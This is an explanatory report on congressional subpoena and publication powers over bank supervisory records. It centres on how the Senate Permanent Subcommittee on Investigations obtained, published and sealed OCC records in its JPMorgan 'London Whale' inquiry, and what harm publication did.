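Deliberately defying a congressional subpoena is a misdemeanor, so a committee that is refused can seek a criminal prosecution. Under the statute, the committee reports the refusal to the full House or Senate, and if the chamber votes for contempt, its presiding officer refers the case to a federal prosecutor. That prosecutor works for the Justice Department, however, so the executive branch decides whether to charge its own official. The Congressional Research Service (2012) concluded that criminal contempt would probably fail against executive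 officials "in many, if not most, circumstances".

Recent events show even more clearly how much Congress depends on prosecutors. In 2025, after the change of administration, the Justice Department stopped defending Navarro's conviction and had its own brief struck from the record, so the D.C. Circuit heard argument only from Navarro's side. On 6 August 2026, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the subcommittee's parent, voted along party lines to hold Anthony Fauci in contempt for refusing to answer questions about the response to COVID-19. Covington's *Fauci Contempt Vote Underscores Renewed Stakes of Congressional Testimony* (2026) notes that the Justice Department will decide whether to prosecute him. A witness's risk of punishment may depend on whether he is a friend or an enemy of the administration.

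The Senate can also sue to enforce a subpoena. Under *28 USC 1365*, the federal trial court in Washington can order a person to comply and punish further refusal as contempt of court. But the statute excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity, unless they refuse for personal reasons, such as the risk of self-incrimination, and are not also raising an objection that the executive branch has authorized. The Senate therefore could not use the statute against a Comptroller who withheld examination files on the government's behalf.

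The House has no such statute but has sued executive officials anyway. In August 2020 a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that the House could not bring these suits, but the full court later vacated that ruling, as *House Subpoena Power Wins* recounts. Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* offers another basis for them, the courts' general power to stop unlawful conduct by officials. It is unclear whether the Senate could also sue on this basis, because an official would point to the exclusion in the Senate's statute.

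In principle, either house could still arrest someone who defies a subpoena, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. The Congressional Research Service describes a power to detain people until they comply. But arresting the head of a federal agency would start a constitutional dispute that few committees would want over a supervisory letter.

### A subpoena to the bank

The bank has its own copies of its supervisory letters and can't claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department has less reason to shield it from prosecution. The Senate can also use the civil statute, but the text in the U.S. Code covers "any natural person" and bodies acting under state authority, and does not name private corporations. Addressing the subpoena to an officer of the bank is therefore safer.

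The subcommittee took this approach with Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, an advertising website. When he withheld documents, the subcommittee won two court orders directing him to produce them, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Carl Ferrer* (2017).

A bank would be in a more awkward position than Backpage, because it needs the OCC's permission to disclose supervisory records. DLA Piper (2026) lists regulatory confidentiality among the objections companies have to manage, and warns that a company that fails to respond may create a record that others can use against it. The sensible course is for the bank to tell Congress and the OCC about the conflict at once, and to ask the OCC either to consent or to deliver the documents itself.

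If the OCC refused consent, its regulation seems unlikely to defeat a subpoena, because the committee's power comes from the Constitution and Congress has expressly preserved its own right to inspect national banks. A committee doesn't normally face this problem when it seeks the bank's own emails and trading records.

### Publishing the records

Courts will not stop a committee from publishing a document it already has. By the time the appeals court decided *Ferrer*, Ferrer had turned over some of the documents and the subcommittee had finished its report. He asked the court to order the documents returned or destroyed, or at least to forbid their publication. The court held that the separation of powers, including the Speech or Debate Clause, prevented it from doing any of this.

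The Speech or Debate Clause protects official publication, but not everything a senator might do with a secret document. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected these acts. It did not protect his alleged arrangement with a private publisher, Beacon Press, which neither the Senate nor the committee had authorized. A senator therefore cannot be sued or prosecuted for quoting a supervisory letter in a committee report, but may not be protected when giving the letter to a newspaper.

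Official reports carry some legal risk too, though not for the members who write them. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), a House committee's report on Washington's public schools had reproduced named pupils' test papers and disciplinary records. The Supreme Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for preparing the report, but that the officials who printed and distributed it could be liable if they circulated it more widely than legislative work required. The Congressional Research Service's *Speech or Debate Clause Constitutional Immunity* likewise treats distribution outside the legislative sphere as unprotected. It is unclear how this applies to a report that a committee posts on its own website, because the public can read it there as easily as other legislators can.

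The protection is at issue again. After the elections of November 2026, the White House Counsel warned an incoming House chairman that Democrats' planned investigations might be criminal, and a federal prosecutor in Texas sent him and four Democratic senators demands to preserve documents. Vladeck (2026), in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn’t a Crime*, calls the threats of prosecution empty. That seems right for committee work, because the clause bars criminal as well as civil judgments.

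The clause does not stop the Senate from punishing its own members. Under Rule XXIX of its standing rules, a senator who reveals a committee's confidential business can be expelled, and an employee who does so can be dismissed. A committee that wants to publish a confidential document therefore has to authorize the release under its own rules, so that no senator or employee is acting alone.

### Accommodation

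Congress has rarely used criminal contempt or lawsuits against people who defied its subpoenas, as Garvey (2021) told a House subcommittee. Far more often, the committee and the agency negotiate an *accommodation*, an agreement on what the agency will hand over, in what form, and what the committee may publish.

The courts encourage Congress and the executive branch to negotiate disputes over confidential records. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked it to help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, so the Justice Department sued the company to stop it. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit declined to rule for either side. It told them that the Constitution implicitly required them "to seek optimal accommodation", and it set up a procedure for the subcommittee to inspect edited memos and check a sample against the originals.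 The government could try the same kind of suit against a bank that was about to give a committee its supervisory letters.

Regulators have a reasonable case for insisting on terms for access. *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) reports a concern that too much congressional involvement could undermine regulators' independence, and warns that wider access could lead to improper exposure. A senator who reads the file on an open examination could press the examiners to go easy on a bank in his state. The objection is much weaker once the examination is over and the committee wants to know whether the examiners did their job. The Congressional Research Service also observes that outsiders can hardly judge that without the confidential records.

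Under such terms, an agency may let staff read documents at its offices, black out customers' names, or ask for warning before the committee publishes. Pujo's subcommittee offered similar terms in its last request to the Comptroller, in December 1912. It asked only about loans of $1 million or more, and promised to keep irrelevant transactions confidential and disclose only those it needed to question witnesses about. Congress has also written terms into law, allowing the Federal Reserve to ask its oversight committees to keep the information it reports to them about emergency lending confidential.

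A regulator probably can't enforce this kind of promise in court, because the reasoning in *Ferrer* would apply to a broken agreement too. It has to rely on the committee's rules and on the senators' awareness that other agencies may be less willing to cooperate with them if they break the agreement.

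## How did the Senate subcommittee get the OCC's records, and what did it publish?

The subcommittee apparently got the OCC's records by asking for them. It published hundreds of pages from the agency's files, mostly emails, meeting notes and reports from the bank. It sealed some of the most formal documents, including at least one supervisory letter and the OCC's review of its own performance. But the staff cited them in their report, so the public still learned some of the OCC's conclusions.

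### How the investigation worked

In nine months, the subcommittee's staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and went through more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. They also conducted over 25 interviews and received over 25 briefings.

Each page the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected has a serial number, with a prefix that identifies where the page came from. The subcommittee listed these numbers for every document cited in its report. The OCC's main series runs past 135,000, while the bank's reaches about 37,600. If the OCC numbered its pages consecutively and handed over most of them, it supplied far more pages than the bank did.

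Other material seems to have arrived in small batches, which the staff numbered. The cited OCC batches are numbered between 6 and 23, which suggests the staff kept returning to the agency with new questions. The FDIC also supplied records, and the subcommittee printed 69 pages of them.

The staff used the interviews to check documents with the people involved. For example, an OCC examiner named Berg had summarized a meeting with the bank in January 2012. Both Berg and John Wilmot, the CIO finance chief who had represented the bank, told the staff that the summary was accurate. At the hearing, Levin could therefore ask why the bank had given the OCC wrong information, without first having to prove that it had.

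The staff could not question the four former London employees who refused to cooperate, but recordings supplied some of the missing evidence. In a call on 16 March 2012 between the traders Bruno Iksil and Julien Grout, one of them said of the false valuations, "I can't keep this going." The speaker added that he did not know where "he" wanted to stop, which implies that someone else was directing them, but the staff could not ask him about it.

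After the hearing, senators sent written questions to the bank and the OCC, and the subcommittee printed the answers in the hearing record. The OCC's answers and their attachments take up about 190 pages.

### Was there a subpoena?

The public evidence suggests that the bank and the agencies cooperated voluntarily. The staff wrote in their report that both had cooperated fully, and Levin thanked the bank's witnesses for appearing without subpoenas. In his opening statement, printed by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he mentioned the subpoena power only to explain why he could not subpoena the four people in London.

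This leaves some doubt about how the subcommittee got the documents. Levin's thanks were for the witnesses' appearance at the hearing, and a company that promptly obeys a subpoena is also cooperating. Some companies ask for a subpoena because a legal order protects them from accusations that they disclosed confidential material voluntarily. JPMorgan had some reason to want that protection, since OCC rules barred it from disclosing supervisory records without permission.

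The OCC had less need of a subpoena, because it owned the records and could decide to share them. Neither the list of hearing exhibits nor the list of documents cited in the report includes a subpoena to the agency. Most likely, the OCC answered requests from the chairman and his staff, knowing that he could issue a subpoena if it refused.

A sealed 83-page document from the bank has the letters "BEP" in its serial number, which may stand for "bank examination privilege". If so, this suggests that the bank separated out supervisory records, which the OCC might want to protect, before the subcommittee received them.

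### What the subcommittee published

The hearing record fills two volumes. The first contains the testimony, the staff report and the main exhibits, and the second contains other documents the staff cited in footnotes. The table below lists the material that came from the OCC or reported its findings, and the items from the bank that the subcommittee sealed.

| Material | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
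| Exhibits 27 and 58 to 78 | 22 documents: 16 sets of internal OCC emails or notes, and six email exchanges between the OCC and the bank | Public, in volume 1 |
| Exhibits 4 and 37 | Bank documents and correspondence from the OCC's files | Public, in volume 1 |
| Exhibits 99 and 101 | The OCC's written answers after the hearing, with attachments | Public, in volume 1 |
| Footnote documents (part of Exhibit 102) | More than 60 further documents from the OCC, about 420 pages in all | Public, in volume 2 |
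| Four OCC spreadsheets | Files that the subcommittee could not print | On a CD that the public may inspect |
| Examination findings in the staff report | The lowered CAMELS rating, and the number and subjects of supervisory letters and Matters Requiring Attention | Findings public |
| Interview records | What examiners, bank employees and others told the staff, except where the report describes it | Not public |
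| Sealed footnote documents | 14 items from the OCC and two from the bank | In the subcommittee's files |
| Exhibit 100b | Attachments to JPMorgan's written answers after the hearing | In the subcommittee's files |

Exhibits 58 to 78 are the most important for judging the OCC. They take up only about 50 pages, but they include examiners' candid remarks to each other about the bank.

### What it sealed

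The subcommittee sealed 17 items: Exhibit 100b and 16 documents cited in footnotes. It gave a title for only one of the 16, a supervisory letter dated 9 March 2012, and identified the rest by serial number.

| Sealed item | Pages | What it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| OCC supervisory letter, "Examination of FSI Stress Testing Framework" | Not stated | A letter about how the bank tested its ability to survive a crisis |
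| PSI-OCC-13-000001 to 126 | 126 | Probably the OCC's review of its own performance, dated 26 October 2012 |
| PSI-OCC-17: seven documents, numbered 000001–002, 003–004, 005–007, 015–018, 019–024, 025–028 and 029–032 | 25 | Possibly supervisory letters, judging by their length |
| PSI-OCC-18-000001 to 004 | 4 | Unknown |
| OCC-SPI-00011201 to 203 | 3 | Possibly an attachment to the published document numbered just before it |
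| OCC-SPI-00036145 to 166 | 22 | Unknown |
| OCC-SPI-00038895 | 1 | Unknown |
| OCC-SPI-00065657 | 1 | Possibly an attachment to the published document numbered just before it |
| JPM-CIO 0003590 to 596 | 7 | A bank document whose first two pages are public |
| JPM-CIO-PSI-H-BEP 0006817 to 899 | 83 | Possibly supervisory material held by the bank |
| Exhibit 100b | Not stated | Attachments to the bank's written answers |

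Surprisingly, the subcommittee printed emails containing some of the examiners' frankest opinions, even though the bank examination privilege covers such opinions. One OCC official mocked the bank's "make believe voodoo magic" hedge, and another doubted the bank's explanation of its reserves. The documents known to be sealed are more polished and were presumably written with more care.

The subcommittee did not explain its choices in the document list. One plausible reason is that a supervisory letter or full review may cover parts of the bank unrelated to the trades, while staff could select individual emails about them. Another is that some of the OCC's criticisms were recent and the bank was still correcting the problems. The OCC may also have asked for particular documents to stay private.

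The staff disclosed conclusions from sealed documents in the report, citing the October 2012 review and stating that the bank's CAMELS rating had fallen. At the hearing, Levin also disclosed the rating of the bank's management. The seal mainly prevented outsiders from reading the rest of each document and checking whether the staff had represented it fairly.

### What the records showed about the bank

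The public already had JPMorgan's account from Dimon's Senate testimony and the January 2013 report by the bank's own task force. A bank spokesperson told reporters on 10 April 2012 that regulators knew about the trades, and Braunstein told analysts the same three days later. Outsiders could not check those statements, or what the bank had told its examiners, without the regulators' records.

Exhibit 58, Berg's summary of the meeting on 30 January 2012, is strong evidence against them. He recorded that the CIO's "mark-to-market" book, the positions it revalued at current prices, was "decreasing in size in 2012". The bank also expected the book's risk-weighted assets to fall from $70 billion to $40 billion. The book consisted mainly of the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which instead tripled by the end of March.

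The bank could argue in its defense that Wilmot was describing a plan. Drew told the senators that she had also described the portfolio as being reduced in her 20 March presentation to a committee of the bank's directors. The OCC may have received the same inaccurate account as the bank's own board, which makes it harder to prove that Wilmot meant to deceive the examiners.

But regardless of the plan, the OCC needed to know what was happening to the portfolio. Iksil had proposed the larger trades four days before the meeting. In early March, the bank's head of quantitative research told the CIO that the portfolio had grown by $33 billion in January and February, though someone in the same email chain disputed his figure. The exhibits on OCC oversight contain no correction sent by the bank before newspapers reported on the trades in April.

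The figures the bank gave on 16 April are harder to defend. It briefed the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC that day, using slides that the subcommittee printed as Exhibit 60. It told them that the portfolio had lost $580 million in the first quarter, but its own books showed a loss of $719 million for the quarter and about $1.25 billion by the day of the briefing.

The first-quarter figure was therefore $139 million too low. The missing April losses mattered even more. A first-quarter figure would not normally include them, but the examiners were trying to decide whether the portfolio was still dangerous, and it had lost over $500 million in about two weeks. The bank had internal evidence of large April losses well before the briefing. According to Exhibit 33, traders on 10 April first reported a loss of $5.7 million for the day, then revised it to $395 million.

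The bank's files also undermined its public claim that the trades were a hedge. In an internal email of April 2012, one employee wrote that the book had moved "into a long position", meaning it would gain if companies' credit improved and lose if it worsened. Another thought the traders "just wanted to improve the carry", or earn more premiums. Braunstein later wrote to the subcommittee that he had been describing the portfolio's design and past performance, not its effectiveness on 13 April. That may be what he meant, but analysts on the call were more interested in what the portfolio was doing at the time.

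The published documents do not prove every accusation the senators made. Levin said JPMorgan had "dodged" the OCC's oversight, partly because it had stopped sending standard reports, but the evidence is consistent with either concealment or carelessness. The CIO did not send its monthly management report from January to April, or its valuation reports for February and March. When Levin asked Drew and Weiland why, both said they did not know. In April, a bank employee apologized to the OCC for not sending the February valuation report and then supplied the reports for both months.

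### What they showed about the OCC

The same files also embarrassed the OCC. Levin told the hearing that the OCC "fell down on the job". The subcommittee found that the agency had failed to investigate repeated breaches of risk limits, tolerated missing reports and not questioned a new risk model. The agency had also accepted the bank's assurances that the press was exaggerating the problem. Some of these failures had little to do with the bank's false statements, because the OCC already had information that should have worried it.

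The bank told its regulators in January 2012 that a new risk model would cut the CIO's value-at-risk by 44%, and nobody at the OCC objected at the time. In May, after the losses had become serious, an OCC employee went back through the January notices and emailed colleagues to point out the size of the drop. That email is Exhibit 77.

The OCC also knew that the CIO was exceeding its risk limits. One limit capped how much the CIO could lose from small changes in the price of credit protection, and the portfolio exceeded it by 1,000% for months. When the OCC asked about it in April, the bank replied that it would replace the measure with "something more sensible". Examiners could have used the bank's own rule to demand action, because the OCC had a copy of bank slides from March stating that a business over its limit had to reduce its exposure immediately unless it received special approval.

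Exhibit 66 shows that officials considered the matter closed in mid-April. The OCC's market summary for the following week noted that the CIO had exceeded its $1 billion stress limit, a cap on its estimated losses in a crisis, for the second week running.

JPMorgan should have sent the missing reports, but the OCC should have noticed when they stopped. In Exhibit 59, from April, one OCC employee asks another whether the CIO's reports are still arriving, since "I don't recall seeing it lately." The reports could have alerted examiners to the portfolio's growth, so a reminder in February might have helped more than the urgent requests in May.

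Exhibit 71, a set of internal emails from May 2012, shows that the OCC's difficulties with the CIO had begun earlier. In the emails, an official recalls that after the OCC issued a warning about the CIO in 2010, Drew telephoned an examiner in London and "sternly" discussed the OCC's conclusions for 45 minutes. She told him that senior management, including Dimon, fully understood the CIO's investment decisions.

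The OCC did not follow up its warning for two years, which is more damaging than the difficult phone call. Drew was entitled to disagree with her regulator, and the call does not prove that the examiners gave in. But the OCC could have withdrawn the criticism if she had persuaded it, or checked whether the bank had fixed the problem. It did neither, and secrecy can hide this kind of mistake indefinitely, because investors did not know that the warning existed.

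The OCC also seems to have passed the bank's explanation on to Congress. Exhibit 75 contains handwritten notes from May 2012, apparently for a briefing of Senate Banking Committee staff. According to the notes, the trades were an effort to hedge the bank's credit risk, which is a common practice and can be a sound one. The "voodoo magic" email dates from the same month. The two documents may reflect different officials or different days, but they show why a committee might want an agency's internal emails as well as its briefings.

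Some of the exhibits are more favorable to the OCC. In May, its examiners asked for detailed daily profits and losses even though they expected the bank to object. When the daily figures stopped after one day, an examiner noticed immediately. Other examiners questioned the traders' valuations because they differed from those of JPMorgan's trading partners by hundreds of millions of dollars. Such disputes matter because the parties to a derivatives contract usually have to post collateral based on its current value.

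In June, the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, insisted to the OCC that the books were not mismarked. This puzzled the examiners, because the bank had settled its collateral disputes by accepting the other side's prices, which seemed to them an admission that its own were wrong. The bank restated its earnings the following month. Although the OCC had missed the trades for months, its staff were asking the right questions by June.

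The subcommittee kept the interview records private and its staff chose which emails to print, so it is less clear how individual examiners would explain their earlier decisions.

### The recommendations

Levin presented seven main recommendations at the hearing:

- Regulators should require banks to identify investment portfolios with large derivatives holdings and report regularly on how they perform. They should also look for derivatives trading that a bank has not disclosed.
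- A bank that calls a trade a hedge should have to identify what it is hedging, explain how the trade reduces the risk, and show how it tested this.
- Regulators should encourage banks to use independent pricing services. Banks should have to disclose valuation disputes, and justify prices that differ from the midpoint of the market.
- Banks and regulators should investigate breaches of risk limits and take action to reduce the risk.
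- Banks should have to disclose any new risk model that substantially lowers their estimated risk, and regulators should check it for manipulation.
- Regulators should finish the rules for the Volcker Rule, part of a 2010 law that restricts banks from trading for their own profit.
- Regulators should also finish stronger capital rules and make sure that banks hold enough capital to cover losses on derivatives.

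The first five recommendations respond closely to what the subcommittee found in the records. The OCC's files were particularly useful for the recommendations on risk limits and models. They showed that giving examiners more information would not be enough, because JPMorgan had already told its regulators about the new model and some of the limit breaches. The recommendations therefore also asked regulators to investigate such warnings. The last two recommendations depended less on the confidential records, since Congress and the regulators had begun work on those rules before the investigation.

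In its seven recommendations, the subcommittee urged banks to tell their regulators more and regulators to respond more forcefully. None of the recommendations would have made examination findings public.

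## What did the regulators object to, and did publication do harm?

The OCC does not seem to have objected publicly when the subcommittee published its records. Its officials testified that they had supported the inquiry, and they answered questions about their own emails in detail. The usual arguments for secrecy still apply, and the hearing produced some evidence on each. JPMorgan came to no obvious harm after the Senate disclosed its lowered management rating, but it was so large and profitable that its experience is little guide to how a weaker bank would fare.

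### The OCC's position

Thomas Curry, the Comptroller, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his agency had "supported" the inquiry and looked forward to cooperating further. Scott Waterhouse, who led the OCC's team at the bank, said he and several of his staff had been pleased to help. Neither complained that the subcommittee had printed internal emails or quoted confidential findings. Curry called the recommendations thoughtful and, when Levin went through them one by one, agreed with most of them at least in principle.

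The OCC had taken the same position the day before, when the report came out. According to the trade newspaper American Banker, the agency said it was "very disappointed that the bank misinformed the OCC" and admitted that it could have done more. The newspaper reported no complaint about confidentiality.

OCC officials even made more information public. Levin asked Curry whether the agency had found unsafe practices in five areas, including the bank's management, and Curry said yes to each. Michael Sullivan, who had led the OCC's review of its own performance, said the agency had refused to let JPMorgan use a new risk model from September 2012 to calculate its regulatory capital. Regulators normally keep such decisions confidential.

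The OCC may have objected in private, perhaps while the staff were deciding what to seal, but the list of hearing exhibits includes no letter on the subject. Levin did begin a question to Sullivan by saying that he would not get into "the OCC's evaluation of JPMorgan's models". He may have been keeping to an agreement or just avoiding unfinished supervisory work.

Even if the OCC did bargain for the seal, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations still disclosed some of the sealed documents' contents. Footnotes in the staff report identify many of the documents, including seven supervisory letters that the OCC sent the bank between July and December 2012. The Subcommittee quoted from six of those letters.

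The agency has been much less accommodating to people who sue banks. Two years after the hearing, a Pennsylvania pension fund suing Bank of America was seeking some 30,000 documents that the bank had withheld under the bank examination privilege. Only 263 had come from a regulator, and 1,052 had gone to one. The rest had never left the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2015) examined a sample of 40, claimed the privilege over them, and asked the judge to order no disclosure, partly to preserve candid communication between banks and regulators.

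The OCC still believed in secrecy after 2013, so its silence about the Senate report does not mean that it approved of publication. But the objections discussed below are inferences from the general case for secrecy, and the OCC is not known to have raised them about this report.

### Would banks share less?

The best evidence for this worry dates from August 2011, when JPMorgan stopped sending the OCC daily profit and loss figures for its investment bank, a separate business from the CIO. Waterhouse testified that his examiners assumed a computer fault on the first day and asked about it on the second. The question reached Douglas Braunstein, then the chief financial officer, who restored the reports. When Jamie Dimon found out in a conversation with Waterhouse and Braunstein, he raised his voice and said the decision had been his to make.

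The bank explained that data had leaked. Waterhouse recalled that nobody attributed the leaks to the OCC, and he thought the bank did not know whether they came from a regulator or from its own staff. But Braunstein told the senators at the hearing that "a number of regulators had had breaches" and that the bank wanted to be sure only regulators received the figures, according to American Banker.

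JPMorgan believed that information it gave to regulators was getting out, so it withheld some, although it had no right to. This supports the worry that publication makes banks less open with regulators. A bank that expects Congress to publish its regulator's files has a similar motive to withhold information, and perhaps a stronger one, because a Senate report has far more readers than most leaks.

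But the subcommittee can't have caused the cutoff, because Levin's office did not begin asking about the trades until April 2012. Any leaks in 2011 happened under the ordinary confidentiality rules, so they are a better argument for handling data carefully than for keeping it from Congress. Leaks may not have been the only reason for the cutoff. Dimon also pressed Waterhouse on why the OCC needed the figures and said that it could supervise the bank without so much detail. If he had been worried only about leaks, he could have asked for better security.

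Senators and regulators replied that a bank has no choice in the matter. John McCain asked whether JPMorgan stopped complying with regulations whenever it was concerned about something. Curry recalled that, as banking commissioner of Massachusetts, he had kept on his wall a 1784 bank charter, signed by John Hancock, that gave state examiners "full and free access" to the bank's books. This is a good answer for documents, but a right to see the books does not make bankers share worries they would rather keep to themselves.

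JPMorgan sent the OCC more information while the Senate was investigating. It began daily reports on the Synthetic Credit Portfolio in mid-May 2012, and Waterhouse said the bank was still sending them at the time of the hearing. According to Sullivan, the bank had also started telling the OCC about every significant change to its value-at-risk models. The OCC was pressing the bank hard by then and could punish it, so a bank in good standing might behave differently. Still, a determined regulator seems able to get a lot of information from a bank even when the bank knows senators may read it.

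Openness also has limits. Ashley Bacon, the bank's acting chief risk officer, told Senator Ron Johnson that regulators would find it "incredibly difficult" to understand a problem that the bank did not understand. The OCC also did not use much of the information it already had, including the bank's reports that the CIO had exceeded its risk limits 170 times in the first quarter of 2012, up from six in the previous quarter.

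Nobody seems to have measured whether banks became less forthcoming after March 2013. That would be hard to do, because regulators can't count what banks choose not to tell them.

### Would examiners write less frankly?

Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published several emails that their writers would surely have worded differently for the public. On 11 May 2012, the day after JPMorgan announced its $2 billion loss, Michael Brosnan, the head of the OCC's large bank supervision, advised Curry that he saw no safety issue in the numbers, only an embarrassment for the bank's leaders. Curry wrote back, "Isn't it a little more than an embarrassment issue?" Brosnan answered that JPMorgan was good at managing financial risk, but that people make mistakes. The Subcommittee printed the exchange and remarked that the bank had later proved Brosnan wrong.

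An official who reads this may decide to telephone next time. Exposure had already made Brosnan himself more guarded after a smaller embarrassment. On 12 May, relying on his information, the OCC told Senator Robert Corker's staff that the trades would have been legal under the proposed Volcker Rule. Corker repeated this in public, and the OCC had to withdraw it two days later. Brosnan then wrote to colleagues that he would "now be reserved" and leave some room for interpretation. He meant in statements to outsiders, where more caution was probably a good thing, not in examination notes.

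Bank employees behaved in a similar way. In March 2012 Patrick Hagan, an analyst at the CIO, sent an email about sorting the portfolio's trades so as to get the lowest possible capital requirement. A colleague in New York's risk-modeling group telephoned and advised him to "not put these things in email". Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, gave him much the same advice the next day. Weiland told the senators that Hagan had misunderstood what the bank was trying to do and that his emails were misleading people. Whatever the motive, employees were already avoiding written records before any senator had asked for them. (It did them little good, because the subcommittee obtained recordings of the calls.)

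It is less clear that examiners would react to the Whale report by hiding their doubts. The report reflected rather well on the OCC staff who had doubted the bank in writing, including the author of the "voodoo magic" email, and badly on the officials who had trusted the bank. An examiner who thinks a committee may read her notes therefore has a reason to write down her suspicions. The greater danger may be that, to protect herself, she writes down so many that her managers can no longer tell which ones she takes seriously.

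Examiners were also blunt with the subcommittee's staff, even though the staff were obviously going to write a report. One said the bank had "lied to" and "deceived" the OCC, and another said the traders had been booking "fictitious profits". But the bank's losses were already a national scandal, so speaking bluntly took little courage.

Frankness probably mattered most in the OCC's review of its own mistakes, which the subcommittee sealed. The review made six recommendations, including closer follow-up of Matters Requiring Attention, and the division that supervises large banks accepted all of them. The OCC also presented the findings to other American and foreign regulators. The subcommittee's staff summarized the main criticisms in their report but left the rest private. That seems a sensible compromise, although whoever writes the next such review will know that a summary could be published.

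### Did the notes mislead?

Examiners write their notes for colleagues who already know the background, so an outsider can easily misread them. Two exhibits at the hearing tested this objection.

Exhibit 66 includes minutes of 18 April 2012 in which an examiner wrote that the "Whale Trade issue is considered closed". When Levin asked about the line, Waterhouse called it "a poor choice of words" and said the OCC did not regard the matter as closed. He said the OCC had just brought in trading experts, who were starting to examine the portfolio, and the examiner had meant that they should wait for information the bank had promised.

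Other evidence partly supports him. On 19 April, an examiner emailed the bank to ask about one of the limits the CIO had exceeded, so someone at the OCC was clearly still looking. But the staff also relied on the OCC's own account, writing in their report that the bank's blanket reassurances had led the agency to consider the matter closed by the end of April. Waterhouse conceded that his team had not followed up as aggressively as it should have. The note was loosely worded, but a reader who concluded from it that the OCC had relaxed too soon would have been about right.

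Exhibit 68, Waterhouse's email about the bank's telephone call of 4 May 2012, is a better example of the problem. It puts current losses at about $1.6 billion, but the bank's books showed losses of $2.2 billion for the year by the previous evening. The email therefore seems to show two executives hiding $600 million in losses from their regulator.

But on the morning of the hearing, witnesses from the bank testified that the $1.6 billion covered only the second quarter. Their account fits the figures, since subtracting the $719 million the bank had recorded for the first quarter from the $2.2 billion leaves about $1.5 billion, close to the figure in the email. Waterhouse said he had taken the $1.6 billion as a total, but said of the bank's reading that "it could have been that way".

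Anyone who read only the email could have accused the executives of a lie they may not have told. But keeping the email secret would not have corrected the mistake. Waterhouse had apparently believed his version for ten months, and he reconsidered it because he heard the bank's witnesses contradict it in public.

Selective quotation can mislead too. The "voodoo magic" email and the briefing notes in which the OCC's chief counsel, Julie Williams, called the trades a hedge both date from 18 May 2012. A reader who saw only one of them would misjudge what the agency thought. The subcommittee printed both, which is the best remedy for missing context. Letting the people quoted respond also helps. Waterhouse had that chance in public, but the more junior examiners whose emails appear in the exhibits did not testify.

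### Did the lowered rating alarm anyone?

The day before the hearing, the staff report disclosed that the OCC had lowered JPMorgan's management rating, the M in CAMELS. It gave the month of the downgrade and the OCC's reasons, but not the grade itself or whether the bank's overall rating had changed. Levin mentioned the downgrade at the end of the hearing. *Wall Street Journal* reporters wrote that he had "let the penalty slip" and that it was rare for anyone to discuss such a downgrade in public, in an excerpt reprinted in Better Markets' *J.P. Morgan Gets Regulatory Slap* (2013). The disclosure was almost certainly deliberate, since the staff had already put it in the report.

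On 20 March, HuffPost repeated the *Journal*'s finding that the grade had dropped from 2 to 3, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. A 3 means that the board's abilities "may be insufficient", according to Fox Business' *U.S. regulator downgrades JPMorgan management rating*, which attributed the details to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. Someone had also described the comments on the confidential scorecard. According to the summary of them in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *JPMorgan Bosses Hit by Bank Regulator*, the London trades were not the only reason for the downgrade.

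Once a committee confirms that a secret exists, it should expect reporters to look for the details, and people who know them may feel freer to talk. The subcommittee had sealed the letter about the rating, but its contents stayed secret for less than a week.

The leaks do not seem to have hurt the bank much. A spokesman said the bank had already fixed many significant issues, and HuffPost noted its record profits and mentioned no withdrawals by depositors. McIntyre (2013), in *J.P. Morgan Management Downgrade*, thought the practical effect might be small and wondered why the government bothered with a rating that had no consequences. The rating's effect is hard to judge from the bank's share price because other news arrived at the same time. The Federal Reserve had just told JPMorgan to resubmit its capital plan or lose the chance to pay more to shareholders, and the bank had agreed to pay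 $546 million to former clients of MF Global, a failed broker.

JPMorgan was unlikely to suffer a run in any case. It had $2.4 trillion in assets and had absorbed the losses. The downgrade was nearly eight months old. The public had known about the losses for ten months and about the OCC's cease-and-desist order for two, so depositors who had stayed had little reason to leave over a middling grade for management. Many probably also assumed that the government would not let the country's largest bank fail.

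The case shows that disclosing a poor rating does not always cause a panic. But it provides no evidence about a small bank that depends on uninsured deposits (those above the amount the government guarantees), where news of a fresh downgrade could still start a run.

### Penalties, lawsuits and reforms

JPMorgan's settlements with its regulators all came after the report. It agreed to most of them in September 2013, for a total of $920 million according to Wall Street On Parade's *JPMorgan Chase and Its Regulators Are Hiding Dark Trading Secrets* (2024).

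The subcommittee's work may have strengthened the regulators' case. Curry promised to investigate "the new information" in the report and take further action if warranted. Waterhouse said that the OCC still had a lot of interesting material to digest. But penalties were likely anyway, since Curry agreed with Levin that the agency would decide on them after checking whether the bank was obeying the January order. The subcommittee could also have given the OCC its evidence privately. Publication mainly added pressure, because the OCC could no longer let the bank off lightly without people noticing.

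Publication probably also helped investors who wanted to sue JPMorgan. The staff described two federal rules against securities fraud and explained which of the bank's public statements from April and May 2012 looked inaccurate or incomplete. Any shareholder's lawyer could read this analysis, together with the examiners' emails, without asking a judge to override the bank examination privilege. The pension fund suing Bank of America did not have this advantage. JPMorgan might reasonably call this a harm, but it is hard to sympathize if the investors had been misled.

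Most of the OCC's known reforms came too early for publication to have caused them. The OCC added derivatives experts to the JPMorgan team in the spring of 2012 and finished its internal review that October. It also took what it called a "clean slate" approach to that year's examinations of the CIO, making the bank supply basic information from scratch to support everything it said about the office. The inquiry was under way for part of this time and may have encouraged the reforms, but it had not yet published any findings.

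The report more clearly influenced the OCC's plans. Curry agreed that examiners should investigate when a new model substantially lowers a bank's estimated risk, and said the OCC would look to add this to its examination procedures and staff training.

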